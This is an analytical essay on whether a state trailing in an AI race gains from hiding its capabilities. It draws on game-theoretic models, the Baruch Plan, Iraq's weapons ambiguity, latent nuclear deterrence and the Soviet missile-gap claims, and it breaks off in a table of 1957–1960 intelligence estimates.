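# Whether opacity benefits the trailing state in an AI race

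## What opacity means and how to judge whether it pays

Opacity is a state's withholding of information about its capability, inputs, pace or plans, so that a rival must estimate them. In a race for a powerful technology, the trailing state (the one behind the leader) usually guards its secrets hardest and objects most to inspection. Secrecy hides its weakness, but it may also lead the rival, which has a head start, to assume the worst. Whether opacity benefits the trailing state should be judged by that state's own interests, and the effects on the leader or on dangers both states share should be assessed separately.

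The Soviet Union faced this choice in June 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, with free access for its inspectors. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources. Moscow would therefore have given up secrets before Washington gave up much. According to Time magazine's summary, the Russians objected that they could not reconcile inspection with national security. The plan failed. Moscow was open to some forms of inspection, however. Cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 Stalin approved inspection bodies under the Security Council, where Moscow held a veto.

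### What a state can hide, and how

A state can hide its level of capability, meaning what its technology can do today, or how fast that level is rising. It can hide its inputs, which for AI are chips, electricity and skilled people, and for atomic weapons in 1946 were uranium ore. It can hide its methods, which a rival could copy, and the locations of its facilities, which a rival could bomb. It can also hide how it intends to use the technology once it has it.

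A trailing state can hide both a low level of capability and a fast rate of progress. In 1946 Moscow's level was a weakness, since it had no bomb, but its speed was closer to a strength. Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945, and the first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. An honest inspector in 1946 would have reported both the level and the speed, and the two findings would have supported different American policies.

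Hiding also takes different forms. A state can stay silent and leave the rival to make its own estimates. It can bluff by making a false claim, usually of strength, as Soviet leaders did in the late 1950s when they boasted of missiles they had only in small numbers. Or it can be deliberately ambiguous, sending signals that fit both strength and weakness without ever settling the question, as Iraq did over its weapons before the 2003 war. If a rival catches a state bluffing, the state's true claims lose value too. A silent state makes no claim that a rival could refute, but others can still read things into its silence. An ambiguous state has to keep sending mixed signals to maintain a doubt that everyone knows it could resolve.

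### The leader's three decisions

Opacity helps or hurts the trailing state only through the leader's response. The leader must decide three things without knowing what the opacity hides.

One of the leader's decisions is whether to attack. If the leader is unsure whether its target can hit back hard, it may hold off, which is deterrence by doubt. The same uncertainty can make an attack more likely when the leader worries more about the target's future strength than its current strength. Preventive action is force or sabotage used to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later, and the classic motive for it is a hidden programme that might be close to success.

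Opacity can also affect concessions in negotiations. A trailing state that might be strong can ask for more than one that is plainly weak. But the talks can fail if it asks for too much or if the leading state decides it is bluffing.

The last is how fast to develop the technology. A leader that thinks its lead is safe can slow down and take precautions. One that suspects a rival is close behind may speed up, and the trailing state then falls further behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly lists uncertainty about the balance of power, along with fear of being overtaken, among the possible triggers of an arms race.

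The leader's doubt about the trailing state's strength affects all of these decisions at once. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 30% chance that the trailing state is strong. Attacking looks worthwhile only if that chance is below 20%, and accelerating looks worthwhile only if it is above 25%. At 30%, the leader doesn't attack but races harder. If the trailing state then proves that it is weak, the leader stops racing so hard and attacks. Opacity in this example prevents an attack but makes the leader race harder. These numbers are invented, and with some other numbers there would be no conflict. But one level of doubt may not suit the trailing state in every decision, so a case for opacity based on only one of them is incomplete.

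### Compared with what?

Whether opacity helps depends on what would happen without it, and there are at least three candidates.

Under unilateral disclosure, the trailing state reveals its position and gets nothing in return, except perhaps credibility. Under reciprocal disclosure, it also learns how wide the gap is and whether the leader is preparing an attack. That information is less useful to a state whose spies already supply it, as Soviet spies partly did in the 1940s. Under exposure, the leader's intelligence services discover what the trailing state tried to hide. The trailing state then suffers most of the harms of openness, but gets no credit for candour and can't choose which facts come out. If exposure is likely, secrecy only delays discovery, and its value depends on what the state can do in the meantime.

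What the Baruch Plan shows about opacity depends on whether the alternative is unilateral disclosure or a mutual exchange. In the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch promised the United Nations the information needed to understand his proposals, but withheld further American disclosures until states had ratified the treaty. From the Soviet perspective, the opening stage was close to unilateral disclosure, whatever the later stages offered. The Soviet refusal is therefore weak evidence that a trailing state does better by staying opaque than by joining a mutual exchange. Stalin would probably have rejected a mutual exchange too. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet side, said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, according to the Wilson Center.

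Whether opacity helps also depends on what the state is hiding. Doubt helps a weak state to the extent that the leader overestimates it, and hurts a strong state that the leader underestimates. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken worries that rivals who discount the United States' real but classified capabilities may become overconfident, perhaps enough to use force. A strong state may still have good reason to hide a capability, because a rival that learns of it can work on countering it. According to *Conceal or Reveal?*, a study of secret military capabilities in peacetime, the choice depends on how unusual the capability is and how the adversary is likely to respond. A trailing state is behind by definition, so it counts as strong here if it is closer to catching up, faster or better able to retaliate than the leader would otherwise believe.

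### What a refusal tells the leader

A leader that asks for inspection and gets a refusal has learned something, or at least may think it has. The standard tool for working out how much is Bayes' rule, which is a recipe for changing a belief in the light of evidence (belief updating). Let *p* be the leader's starting probability that the trailing state is strong, *a* the chance that a strong state would refuse inspection, and *b* the chance that a weak one would. After a refusal the probability becomes

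*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose the leader again starts with a 30% estimate that the trailing state is strong. If strong states refuse nine times in ten and weak ones six times in ten, a refusal raises that estimate to 39%. If weak states refuse nine times in ten and strong ones six, a refusal lowers it to 22%. If both always refuse, the estimate stays at 30%, because a refusal doesn't help the leader tell them apart. What the leader should infer from a refusal therefore depends on how often each kind of state would refuse.

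Opacity can protect weak trailing states, but it can also expose strong ones to attack. Suppose three of ten trailing states are strong, and the leader attacks any state it thinks has less than a 20% chance of being strong. If all ten are transparent, the leader attacks the seven weak ones. If all ten are opaque, it gives each a 30% chance of being strong and attacks none. If the leader's threshold is 40% instead, transparency still leads to attacks on the seven weak states, but opacity leads to attacks on all ten, including the three that could have proved their strength. Opacity cannot raise the leader's average estimate across the ten states, so it helps only if that average is already at or above the threshold.

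According to a well-known argument, strong states would not stay silent. Suppose capability runs from level 1 to level 10, every level is equally likely, each state can prove its level without giving anything up, and each wants to look as strong as possible, say for bargaining. If all are silent, the leader assumes the average, 5.5, so every state at level 6 or above gains by disclosing. Silence then implies a level from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so levels 4 and 5 disclose too. This unravelling continues until only the weakest state has nothing to gain from disclosing, and the leader therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness.

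But if states fear a preventive attack most, each wants to look harmless. The weakest then disclose first, followed by progressively stronger states, and the leader takes silence as a sign of the greatest danger. A real trailing state wants to look both strong and harmless, and proving a capability usually has a drawback, since it can reveal the method or site behind it. Both facts make it more likely that some states stay silent.

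People are also less suspicious than the argument requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple laboratory game in which one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. A race for a new technology offers little such feedback. But suspicion is an intelligence agency's job, so it is hard to say how far the result applies to rival states.

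What the leader infers depends on how trailing states behave, and how they behave depends on what they expect the leader to infer. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing course given what the others do, and everyone's beliefs fit the behaviour. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, works through a case with AI companies instead of states. A laboratory finds hard evidence that its model is dangerous and can publish a warning or keep quiet. A warning lets defenders prepare, but a competitor may also take it as a sign that the laboratory has made a breakthrough, and speed up in response. A competitor speeding up hurts an advanced laboratory more, because its lead is more valuable.

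So advanced laboratories warn less often. If the competitor always sped up after a warning, so many advanced laboratories would keep quiet that most warnings would come from less advanced ones, and speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. If it never sped up, advanced laboratories would warn more often, and speeding up would become worthwhile again. Over a wide range of conditions in the model, the competitor therefore speeds up after only some warnings. Among laboratories that hold such evidence, the silent ones are on average further ahead than those that speak, so silence need not mean weakness. This result assumes that the competitor still has a chance to catch up. If the lead were beyond reach, news of it would discourage the competitor, and advanced laboratories would have a reason to speak. Ding also models hiding by the possible front-runner, so a trailing state can learn from the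 logic of selective silence but not from the particular prediction.

States can create the uncertainty themselves. Meirowitz and Sartori's *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* models two states that begin with no secrets, invest in military capacity, and then bargain, going to war if the bargaining fails. In these models, each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact capacity, so opacity can be a rational choice for each even though it exposes both to the risk of a war that neither set out to have.

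None of this determines whether a real leading state will overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress. In October 1947, about 60% of Americans surveyed thought that Russia was making atomic bombs in quantity. Zaidi and Dafoe note that Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project and had better access to secret information than almost anyone, was about as wrong in the other direction.

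### What outsiders can see of an AI programme

AI is an odd case because some parts of a programme are almost impossible to hide and others leave hardly a trace.

Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, is relatively visible because it sits in large buildings that give off heat. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI sites. They counted the cooling units to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw, and used figures for Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips were there. They estimated that the site held the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, so outsiders can find a data center and still be unsure how much compute it holds.

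Someone who knows the total compute still knows little about how a developer used it. Developers usually keep the compute behind each model secret for competitive reasons. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, said in December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train its Claude models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He also said that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, which satellite images can't show.

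Released models give a more direct view. Anyone can download, test and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the former White House official David Edelman compares a closed model to a meal in a restaurant and an open one to having the recipe. A rival can measure either kind to some extent, but with open weights the developer cannot watch the tests or stop them. Chinese companies release many of their models this way, so a good part of China's capability is public whatever its government might prefer. Even so, Edelman said the size of the American lead depends on whom one asks, with answers of three, six or 18 months.

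A released model shows only the minimum its developer can achieve, because the developer may also use better internal models, which it has not released and outsiders cannot measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model compresses text, and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the charts included three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and the last was clearly more capable than the company's best released model. Without that voluntary disclosure, a rival judging by public products would have underestimated Anthropic's capabilities.

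The gap between what developers have and what they show may widen. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only 20% expected public release. Such models would also speed up work on their successors, so an outsider who could not see them would misjudge both how advanced the developer was and how fast it was progressing. In these cases a company hides the models, often for commercial reasons, and its own government may know little more than the rival state does. A trailing state can therefore be opaque without having decided to be, and may not know exactly how far behind it is.

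## How doubt about strength can deter an attack

*Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (Benson and Wen, 2012) traces the phrase "deterrence by doubt" to General Hamdani of Iraq's Republican Guard, who used it to describe Saddam Hussein's policy on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The economist Joel Sobel had already modelled the idea in 1992. In his model, each country has a fixed military strength. Weak countries gain from secrecy because an attacker can't tell them from strong ones, while strong countries dislike it because they can no longer single out weak countries to attack.

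But a trailing state can try to become stronger, and whether it tries may depend on what its rival can see. Baliga and Sjöström (2008) included this choice in their model in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, where opacity sometimes protects the weak state and sometimes leads its rival to attack it by mistake.

### Who knows what, and who moves when

The model's two players are a big power whose advanced weapons are public knowledge (the leader) and a small power that starts without any (the trailing state). Only the leader knows how much it would gain from an attack, and only the trailing state knows whether it is "normal" or what the paper calls "crazy". A crazy state values the weapons more and is more likely to use them in ways that hurt the leader, such as by sharing them with terrorists. It is still rational, so "dangerous" is a better word.

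The trailing state first decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. It learns the result in private and then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost little. Finally, the leader decides whether to attack. The leader loses more by attacking an armed state than an unarmed one. It also loses by leaving an armed state alone, a little if the state is normal and a lot if it is dangerous.

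Leaders come in three types. A dove never attacks, because it would be worse off even if the trailing state were unarmed. A hawk attacks whether or not the trailing state has weapons. An opportunist attacks a state it knows to be unarmed, but holds back from an armed one unless it has special reason to think that state dangerous. Opacity can deter only opportunists, because doubt about the trailing state's weapons doesn't change what doves or hawks do.

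### Why armed and unarmed states both refuse inspection

An unarmed state refuses inspection because proof of its weakness would lead every opportunist to attack. The armed state's refusal is more surprising, since proof of its strength ought to scare opportunists off. But a dangerous state gains more from being left alone with its weapons, so it has more reason to show them in the hope of preventing an attack. If armed states normally stay silent and one of them suddenly shows its weapons, the leader may conclude that it is dangerous and attack, even if the leader is a dove. A normal state can't prove that it is normal, because inspectors can count its weapons but can't certify its intentions.

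According to Baliga and Sjöström, North Korea's vice foreign minister once told visiting American scientists that the United States might act against North Korea if they went home and reported that the North already had nuclear weapons.

The fear of looking dangerous can therefore stop the unravelling in which silence reveals weakness. But the model always has a second equilibrium, in which armed states admit inspectors, the leader doesn't hold it against them, and a refusal shows that a state is unarmed. The trailing state can't choose between these equilibria on its own, because the meaning of a refusal depends on what the leader expects armed states to do.

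### A worked example

The following illustrative numbers are computed from the paper's equations and don't describe real states. An attack lowers the trailing state's payoff by 1 unit. The leader's gain from attacking an unarmed state lies between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely, so half of all possible leaders are doves. If the state is armed, attacking it lowers the leader's payoff by an extra 1. The trailing state has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and leaving a normal state armed lowers the leader's payoff by 0.1.

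In the first case, the leader loses 2 if it leaves a dangerous state armed. A weapons programme succeeds half the time, and weapons reduce the trailing state's loss from an attack by 0.8. The programme costs 0.14. Dividing this by the programme's expected benefit in a war (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4) gives a "normalized cost" of 0.35.

A leader that leaves an armed state alone loses 0.29 on average (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.1). It therefore attacks a state it knows is armed only if its gain is above 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. With this threshold, 14.5% of leaders are hawks and 35.5% are opportunists.

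Suppose that all trailing states are opaque. The normalized cost of a weapons programme is 0.35, so a normal state breaks even on it when the chance of attack is 35%. More than half of leaders would attack if normal states never tried to arm, which would make arming worthwhile, but only 32% would attack if they always tried, which is too few to justify the programme. In equilibrium, normal states try 86% of the time, and leaders attack if their gain is above 0.3, which happens 35% of the time. A state that deviated by proving itself unarmed would raise the chance of attack to 50%. A state that unexpectedly showed its weapons would convince the leader that it was dangerous, and with these numbers every leader would attack.

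To see whether the trailing state would prefer a world of disclosure, let *s* be the chance that its programme succeeds, *L* its loss from an attack, *g* the reduction in that loss if it has weapons, and *e* the cost of inspection. Let *T* be the share of leaders who attack an opaque state but would hold back if they saw that it was armed (the tough opportunists). Let *W* be the share who leave an opaque state alone but would attack if they saw that it was unarmed (the weak opportunists). A normal state's gain from moving to disclosure is

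*s*(*L* − *g*)*T* − (1 − *s*)*LW* − *se*.

The first term is the benefit of disclosure when the state is armed, because it prevents attacks by tough opportunists who would leave the state alone if they knew it was armed. The second term is the protection that disclosure removes when the state is unarmed, because doubt deters weak opportunists. In the first case *T* is 0.205 and *W* is 0.15, so the first two terms come to 0.0205 − 0.075 = −0.0545, and the trailing state prefers opacity whatever inspection costs.

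In the second case, the programme succeeds nine times in ten, but weapons reduce the loss from an attack by only 0.3. The leader loses 1.2 if it leaves a dangerous state armed, and the normalized cost of the programme is 0.2. The first two terms come to 0.0599 − 0.03, or about +0.03. The trailing state is rarely unarmed, so it gains little from doubt, and a mistaken attack hurts it a lot even when it is armed. It prefers disclosure as long as inspection costs less than about 0.033.

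| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the programme succeeds | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of attack if opaque | 35% | 20% |
| Chance of attack under disclosure, if unarmed | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of attack under disclosure, if armed | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Overall chance of attack under disclosure | 32% | 14% |
| Normal state's expected loss if opaque | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Normal state's expected loss under disclosure | 0.40 | 0.17 |

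The losses include the cost of the weapons programme but not the cost of inspection. In both cases opacity makes an attack slightly more likely overall. It still helps the trailing state in the first case because under disclosure the attacks fall mostly on states without weapons, which lose the most. So a state can benefit from deterrence by doubt without being attacked less often. This result depends partly on the assumption that all values of the leader's gain are equally likely. Baliga and Sjöström show that without further assumptions about leaders, the trailing state could prefer either opacity or disclosure.

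### How opacity affects the decision to arm

Opacity can also make the trailing state less likely to build weapons. In the first case under disclosure, a successful weapons programme cuts the chance of attack from 50% to 14.5%, so every state tries to arm. Under opacity, the chance of attack is 35% whether or not the state has weapons, and weapons only reduce the damage if an attack comes. The incentive to build them is therefore weaker, and some normal states don't try.

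But doubt can replace only some arming, because if nobody tried to arm, the leader would have nothing to be unsure about. In the first case, opacity only lowers the chance that the trailing state is armed from 50% to 44%.

The leader can also benefit if its rival arms less. Hawks and doves both want an unarmed rival, and neither needs inspections because the results wouldn't change what they do. Opportunists would act on the results, so they prefer opacity only if it reduces arming enough to outweigh the mistakes they make without inspections. That depends on the cost of weapons. If weapons are very expensive, states don't build them even when everyone can see whether they have them, so the leader gains nothing from tolerating secrecy. If weapons are very cheap, states build them anyway, and opportunists want inspections. At intermediate costs, every type of leader can prefer an opaque rival.

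Opacity can therefore suit the leader while hurting the trailing state. In the second case, opacity lowers the chance that the trailing state is armed from 90% to 78%. Doves and hawks, who make up about 60% of possible leaders, prefer this lower chance. The trailing state would rather disclose, because it suffers from the opportunists' mistakes.

The leader's messages can also affect whether the trailing state arms. For some parameter values, the model has a third equilibrium in which the leader either demands inspections or sends a conciliatory message. Opportunists demand inspections, because only they would act on the results. A trailing state that hears this demand expects to be attacked if it is unarmed, so it tries to arm. Doves send the conciliatory message, and so do hawks, who want their target to stay unarmed until they attack. If hawks are too common compared with doves, the message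 no longer reassures the trailing state, and this equilibrium disappears.

Benson and Wen are more sceptical of opacity. In their model a weapons programme always succeeds, and the leader can either attack the trailing state or pay it to disarm. They find that deterrence by doubt is best for both sides only under limited conditions, and that inspections more often lead to peace without new weapons. They also note that all but four countries had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires inspections, when they wrote. This is weak evidence about a state in the middle of a race, because most of the countries that joined had no weapons programme to hide and no reason to expect an attack.

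### Iraq, 1991–2003

Iraq is the standard example of deterrence by doubt. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council banned Iraq's weapons of mass destruction and tied relief from economic sanctions to cooperation with inspectors. The Iraq Survey Group investigated the weapons after the American-led invasion. *Regime Strategic Intent*, its 2004 report, judged that Iraq's capability "was essentially destroyed in 1991". From then on Iraq hid both how far its old programmes had got and the fact that the weapons were gone.

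*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on Saddam's recordings of his own meetings, describes the first kind. Iraqi officials tried to admit only what they thought the inspectors already knew. At Rashdiya, where Iraq had worked on uranium-enrichment centrifuges, they tore the laboratory down to its frame, removed the topsoil and built an exact replica without detectable traces of uranium. Iraq also secretly destroyed many of the records that could have proved it had disarmed.

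In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors. Iraq rushed to disclose everything he might reveal, and left boxes of documents for the inspectors to find on his chicken farm. The CIA later judged that this was a genuine attempt to come clean. At the time, though, the disclosure came too late to win much trust, and it convinced Western governments that Iraq was good at hiding things.

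The evidence that Saddam wanted people to doubt that he had disarmed comes mainly from after the invasion. Baliga and Sjöström cite a 2006 article by Kevin Woods and colleagues, according to which Saddam told his inner circle that the weapons were gone but "flatly rejected" a suggestion to remove all doubt. He thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. Kessler's *Saddam saw Iran as main enemy, records suggest* reports that Saddam told an FBI interviewer in 2004, after his capture, that he had let the world believe he had the weapons because he was worried about looking weak to Iran, which he had fought from 1980 to 1988. According to the FBI notes quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saddam’s Weapons Bluff Aimed at Iran*, he also thought UN inspectors would have shown the Iranians where they could do the most damage. That would be a reason to hide where Iraq was vulnerable even if everyone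 knew it had disarmed.

*Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new evidence that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran, Israel or his opponents at home. In the recordings, he and his advisers mostly fear that each new admission will bring more punishment. In August 1991 he complained that he had given the Americans "everything" and got nothing in return. By 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, was openly rejecting the view that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons. Inspectors had also begun asking to visit Saddam's palaces, which gave him a personal reason to obstruct them.

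*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) similarly describes an Iraqi leadership that couldn't decide how much to reveal, since both new admissions and continued denial kept the sanctions in place. It also had trouble controlling its own officials. According to the Belfer Center's announcement of a Braut-Hegghammer talk, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*, Iraqi officials acted as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. On this account, some of what looked like a strategy was fear and confusion among these officials.

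The Foreign Service Journal (2010) reports that Saddam felt the United States must know the true state of his programmes. If he believed that, he couldn't have expected uncertainty about them to deter an American attack, which is another reason to doubt that the ambiguity was aimed at Washington.

The recordings are better evidence than the interviews. Saddam made them at the time for his own use, while in 2004 he was a prisoner explaining decisions that had led to his overthrow. *Regime Strategic Intent* warns that many other detainees slanted their accounts for fear of prosecution. Saddam did admit some mistakes, including destroying weapons without UN supervision, according to the National Security Archive's *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (2009). Fear of punishment explains Iraq's behaviour in the 1990s better than a plan to create doubt. A wish to keep Iran uncertain may have contributed,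 but Iraq is a less clear case of deliberate ambiguity than its reputation suggests.

### Did the doubt protect Iraq?

Iran did not attack Iraq between 1991 and 2003, but this is poor evidence that doubt about Iraq's strength deterred it, because Iran might not have attacked anyway. At the end of the Iran-Iraq War in 1988, Saddam said that Iran would be unable to confront Iraq for a decade, according to *Regime Strategic Intent*. His former army chief of staff also thought that Iran's political divisions and military weakness made an attack less likely.

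The United States did attack Iraq, in March 2003. Debs and Monteiro argue on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that it mainly wanted to stop a suspected nuclear programme, which US leaders thought would quickly shift the balance of power towards Iraq. If so, the doubt about Iraq's weapons that might have deterred Iran helped cause the invasion. According to Time's summary of the CIA's later explanation, Saddam had falsely denied having the weapons in the past, so the agency believed he was still lying.

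Historians disagree about how much the weapons mattered. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides them into a security school, which stresses the combined threat of Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which thinks the aim was to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, the United States was close to a hawk in the model's sense, and proof that Iraq had disarmed might not have saved Saddam.

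If the security school is right, the important change was in how dangerous Iraq seemed. In the model, a leader who fears that a rival will pass weapons to terrorists assigns a high probability to that rival being the dangerous type. In the first case of the worked example, that probability was 10%, and 14.5% of leaders were hawks. Raising it to 30% increases the share of hawks to 33.5%. Above about 47%, leaders are more inclined to attack an armed state than an unarmed one, so suspicion of weapons gives them a reason to attack. The same doubt about Iraq's weapons could therefore discourage Iran, which would have worried about retaliation, and provoke the United States, which worried about what Iraq might do if left alone.

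By then Iraq could no longer choose the kind of disclosure the model assumes. It readmitted inspectors in 2002, when it had no programme left to give up. But unlike the model's inspectors, they couldn't quickly prove that Iraq was unarmed, and Iraq had destroyed much of the evidence that would have helped them. A state that hides its weakness should consider whether it will be able to prove it later.

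### How close to a weapon must a state be?

Some states come close to having a nuclear weapon without building one, and try to gain influence from that position. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann calls this latent nuclear deterrence. It includes deterrence by doubt and two strategies that don't require doubt about what the state has now. A state can threaten to build a weapon if others provoke it, or to build one after an attack and then retaliate.

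Fuhrmann's evidence that doubt itself deters is suggestive at best. In *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, Fuhrmann (2025) writes that in the early 1990s the CIA saw a 50-50 chance that North Korea already had one or two nuclear weapons. He thinks this may have influenced some American officials when they considered military action in 1994. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter from his book, describes how Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, feared that Iraq might have a nuclear device ready for his troops. The coalition still launched its ground war that February. Saddam had in fact begun a crash programme the previous August, hoping to have a bomb by April.

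Saddam drew a different lesson from that war. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, he believed his weapons of mass destruction had deterred the coalition from going further than freeing Kuwait. Even if he was right, this would be ordinary deterrence more than deterrence by doubt, because Iraq actually had chemical and biological weapons in 1991.

Fuhrmann concludes from statistical models and 20 case studies that latent deterrence works best when a state has the technology to make the material for a bomb but seems to be holding back from building one. These conditions are hard to combine because a state must be very close to a weapon to make others wonder whether it already has one, and getting that close can look like a race to the bomb. Fuhrmann discusses Tristan Volpe's argument that a state that is too close can no longer reassure others that it will stop, but replies that getting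 closer helps deterrence if the state can convince others of its restraint. He thinks doubt can deter without that reassurance, but is then more likely to provoke a preventive attack or an arms race.

### What hidden AI would have to do

Doubt about its strength can protect a trailing state in an AI race only if the leader is considering an attack but hasn't decided. Doubt makes no difference to a dove, a leader that would never bomb or sabotage its rival's data centers, or to a hawk, a leader that has decided to attack however strong its rival turns out to be.

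The hidden AI must also be able to hurt the attacker, as a nuclear weapon can. An AI system that speeds up research or makes companies more productive can be very valuable without being able to harm a state that attacks it. To deter an attack, the AI would have to be able to do something like disable the attacker's power grid or make the trailing state's weapons much more effective, and the leading state would have to believe this was possible.

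The AI must also be able to respond in time. A state can store copies of a trained model in many places, but running a large model takes many chips, and these may be in the data centers that the attacker hits first. If the trailing state needed months to get its AI working again, its retaliation would be delayed, and the attacker could strike again in the meantime. Doubt is more useful as a deterrent if the AI might be running somewhere the attacker can't reach, or if it has already prepared a response that doesn't depend on the data centers.

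Suppose instead that the trailing state's AI can't yet hurt an attacker but could become very dangerous later. In the model's terms, attacking an advanced trailing state then does the leader little more harm than attacking a less advanced one, while leaving it alone could do the leader great harm. The leader has more reason to attack a state that might be advanced than one that is plainly far behind, so the trailing state is safer if the leader thinks it is weak. Baliga and Sjöström leave this problem to future work, but note that real weapons programmes have several steps, and that a state partway through may be vulnerable to an attack that would be unlikely once it had finished.

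## Bargaining with hidden strength and the Soviet missile claims of 1957–1962

A leading state that doesn't want to attack may still have to negotiate, and the terms it offers depend on what it expects to happen if talks fail. If it can't tell whether the trailing state is strong, it may offer a weak state the terms it would offer a strong one.

### What an uncertain leader offers

Suppose a leading state and a trailing state are dividing something worth 100. If they can't agree, they fight, and each suffers losses of 10. A strong trailing state would win 60 and have 50 left after its losses, while a weak one would win 30 and have 20 left. A leader that knew which kind it faced would offer 50 to a strong state or 20 to a weak one, and there would be no fight.

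Now suppose the leader thinks there is a 30% chance that the trailing state is strong. If the leader based its offer on its average belief, it would offer 29 (0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 20), so a weak state would gain 9 from the leader's doubt.

But a strong state would rather fight than accept 29, and a weak one would settle for less. A careful leader chooses between offering 20, which only a weak state accepts, and 50, which both accept. Offering 50 leaves the leader with 50, while offering 20 leaves it with 80 if the state is weak and 30 if the state is strong and fights, or 65 on average. So the leader offers 20, and the weak state gains nothing from opacity. Offering 50 is better only when the leader thinks the chance of strength is above 60%, and the weak state's share then jumps from 20 to 50. A little doubt may therefore gain a weak state nothing in negotiations, which gives it a reason to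 boast as well as to keep quiet.

Opacity also leads to fights that disclosure would prevent, because a leader that can't see a state's strength may make the low offer, which a strong state refuses. States can create this uncertainty themselves, as they do in the models of *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*. Using the same invented numbers, suppose the trailing state starts out weak and can make itself strong by spending 10 where the leader can't see. If the leader were sure that the state had armed, it would offer 50, and the state would do better to save the 10. But the leader can't be sure that the state hasn't armed either, because it would then offer only 20, and the state would do better to arm and fight. In equilibrium the state arms 60% of the time, the leader makes the high offer two times in three, and they fight whenever an armed state gets the low offer, which happens 20%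 of the time.

If the leader could see what the trailing state had built, the trailing state would always arm, accept 50 and never fight. It would have 40 after paying for its weapons, the same as its average under secrecy. In this example, opacity creates a one-in-five chance of war without making the trailing state better off.

### Sputnik and the claim of mass production

The Soviet Union tried to bargain with missiles it didn't have. In 1957 it trailed the United States in nuclear forces that could reach the other country's territory. On 26 August it announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

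Both achievements were real, but the missile, which the Americans called the SS-6, was a poor weapon. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of CIA histories and documents, explain that it needed an enormous amount of supporting equipment and that its fuel couldn't stay in the missile for long. American analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better model.

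Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, gave the opposite impression. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept a German peace treaty that would have ended their rights in West Berlin. On 5 February 1959, before that deadline, he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June, although nobody had found a launch site outside the test range.

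### American estimates, 1957–1961

Radar and other sensors let the Americans follow Soviet missile tests closely, but they had very little evidence about production and deployment. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for national intelligence estimates, described the problem in a February 1961 note that survives in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). He wrote that analysts had fairly firm evidence of how the missile performed, but so little on production and deployment that they would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave numbers anyway because they thought the threat was too important to leave them out.

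In November 1957 the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. In December they revised the date to between mid-1960 and mid-1961. They became less alarmed as Soviet tests came more slowly than expected. A panel of outside experts had predicted 30 to 40 tests by July 1959, but by August there had been only 25.

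The agencies also began to disagree. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the Air Force's 1960 forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers for mid-1961 was four times that of the Army and Navy. The table shows each agency's forecast.

| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy | State Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles | – | – | – |
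| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | Low end of main range | High end of main range |
| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | 200 | 50 | Between CIA and Air Force |
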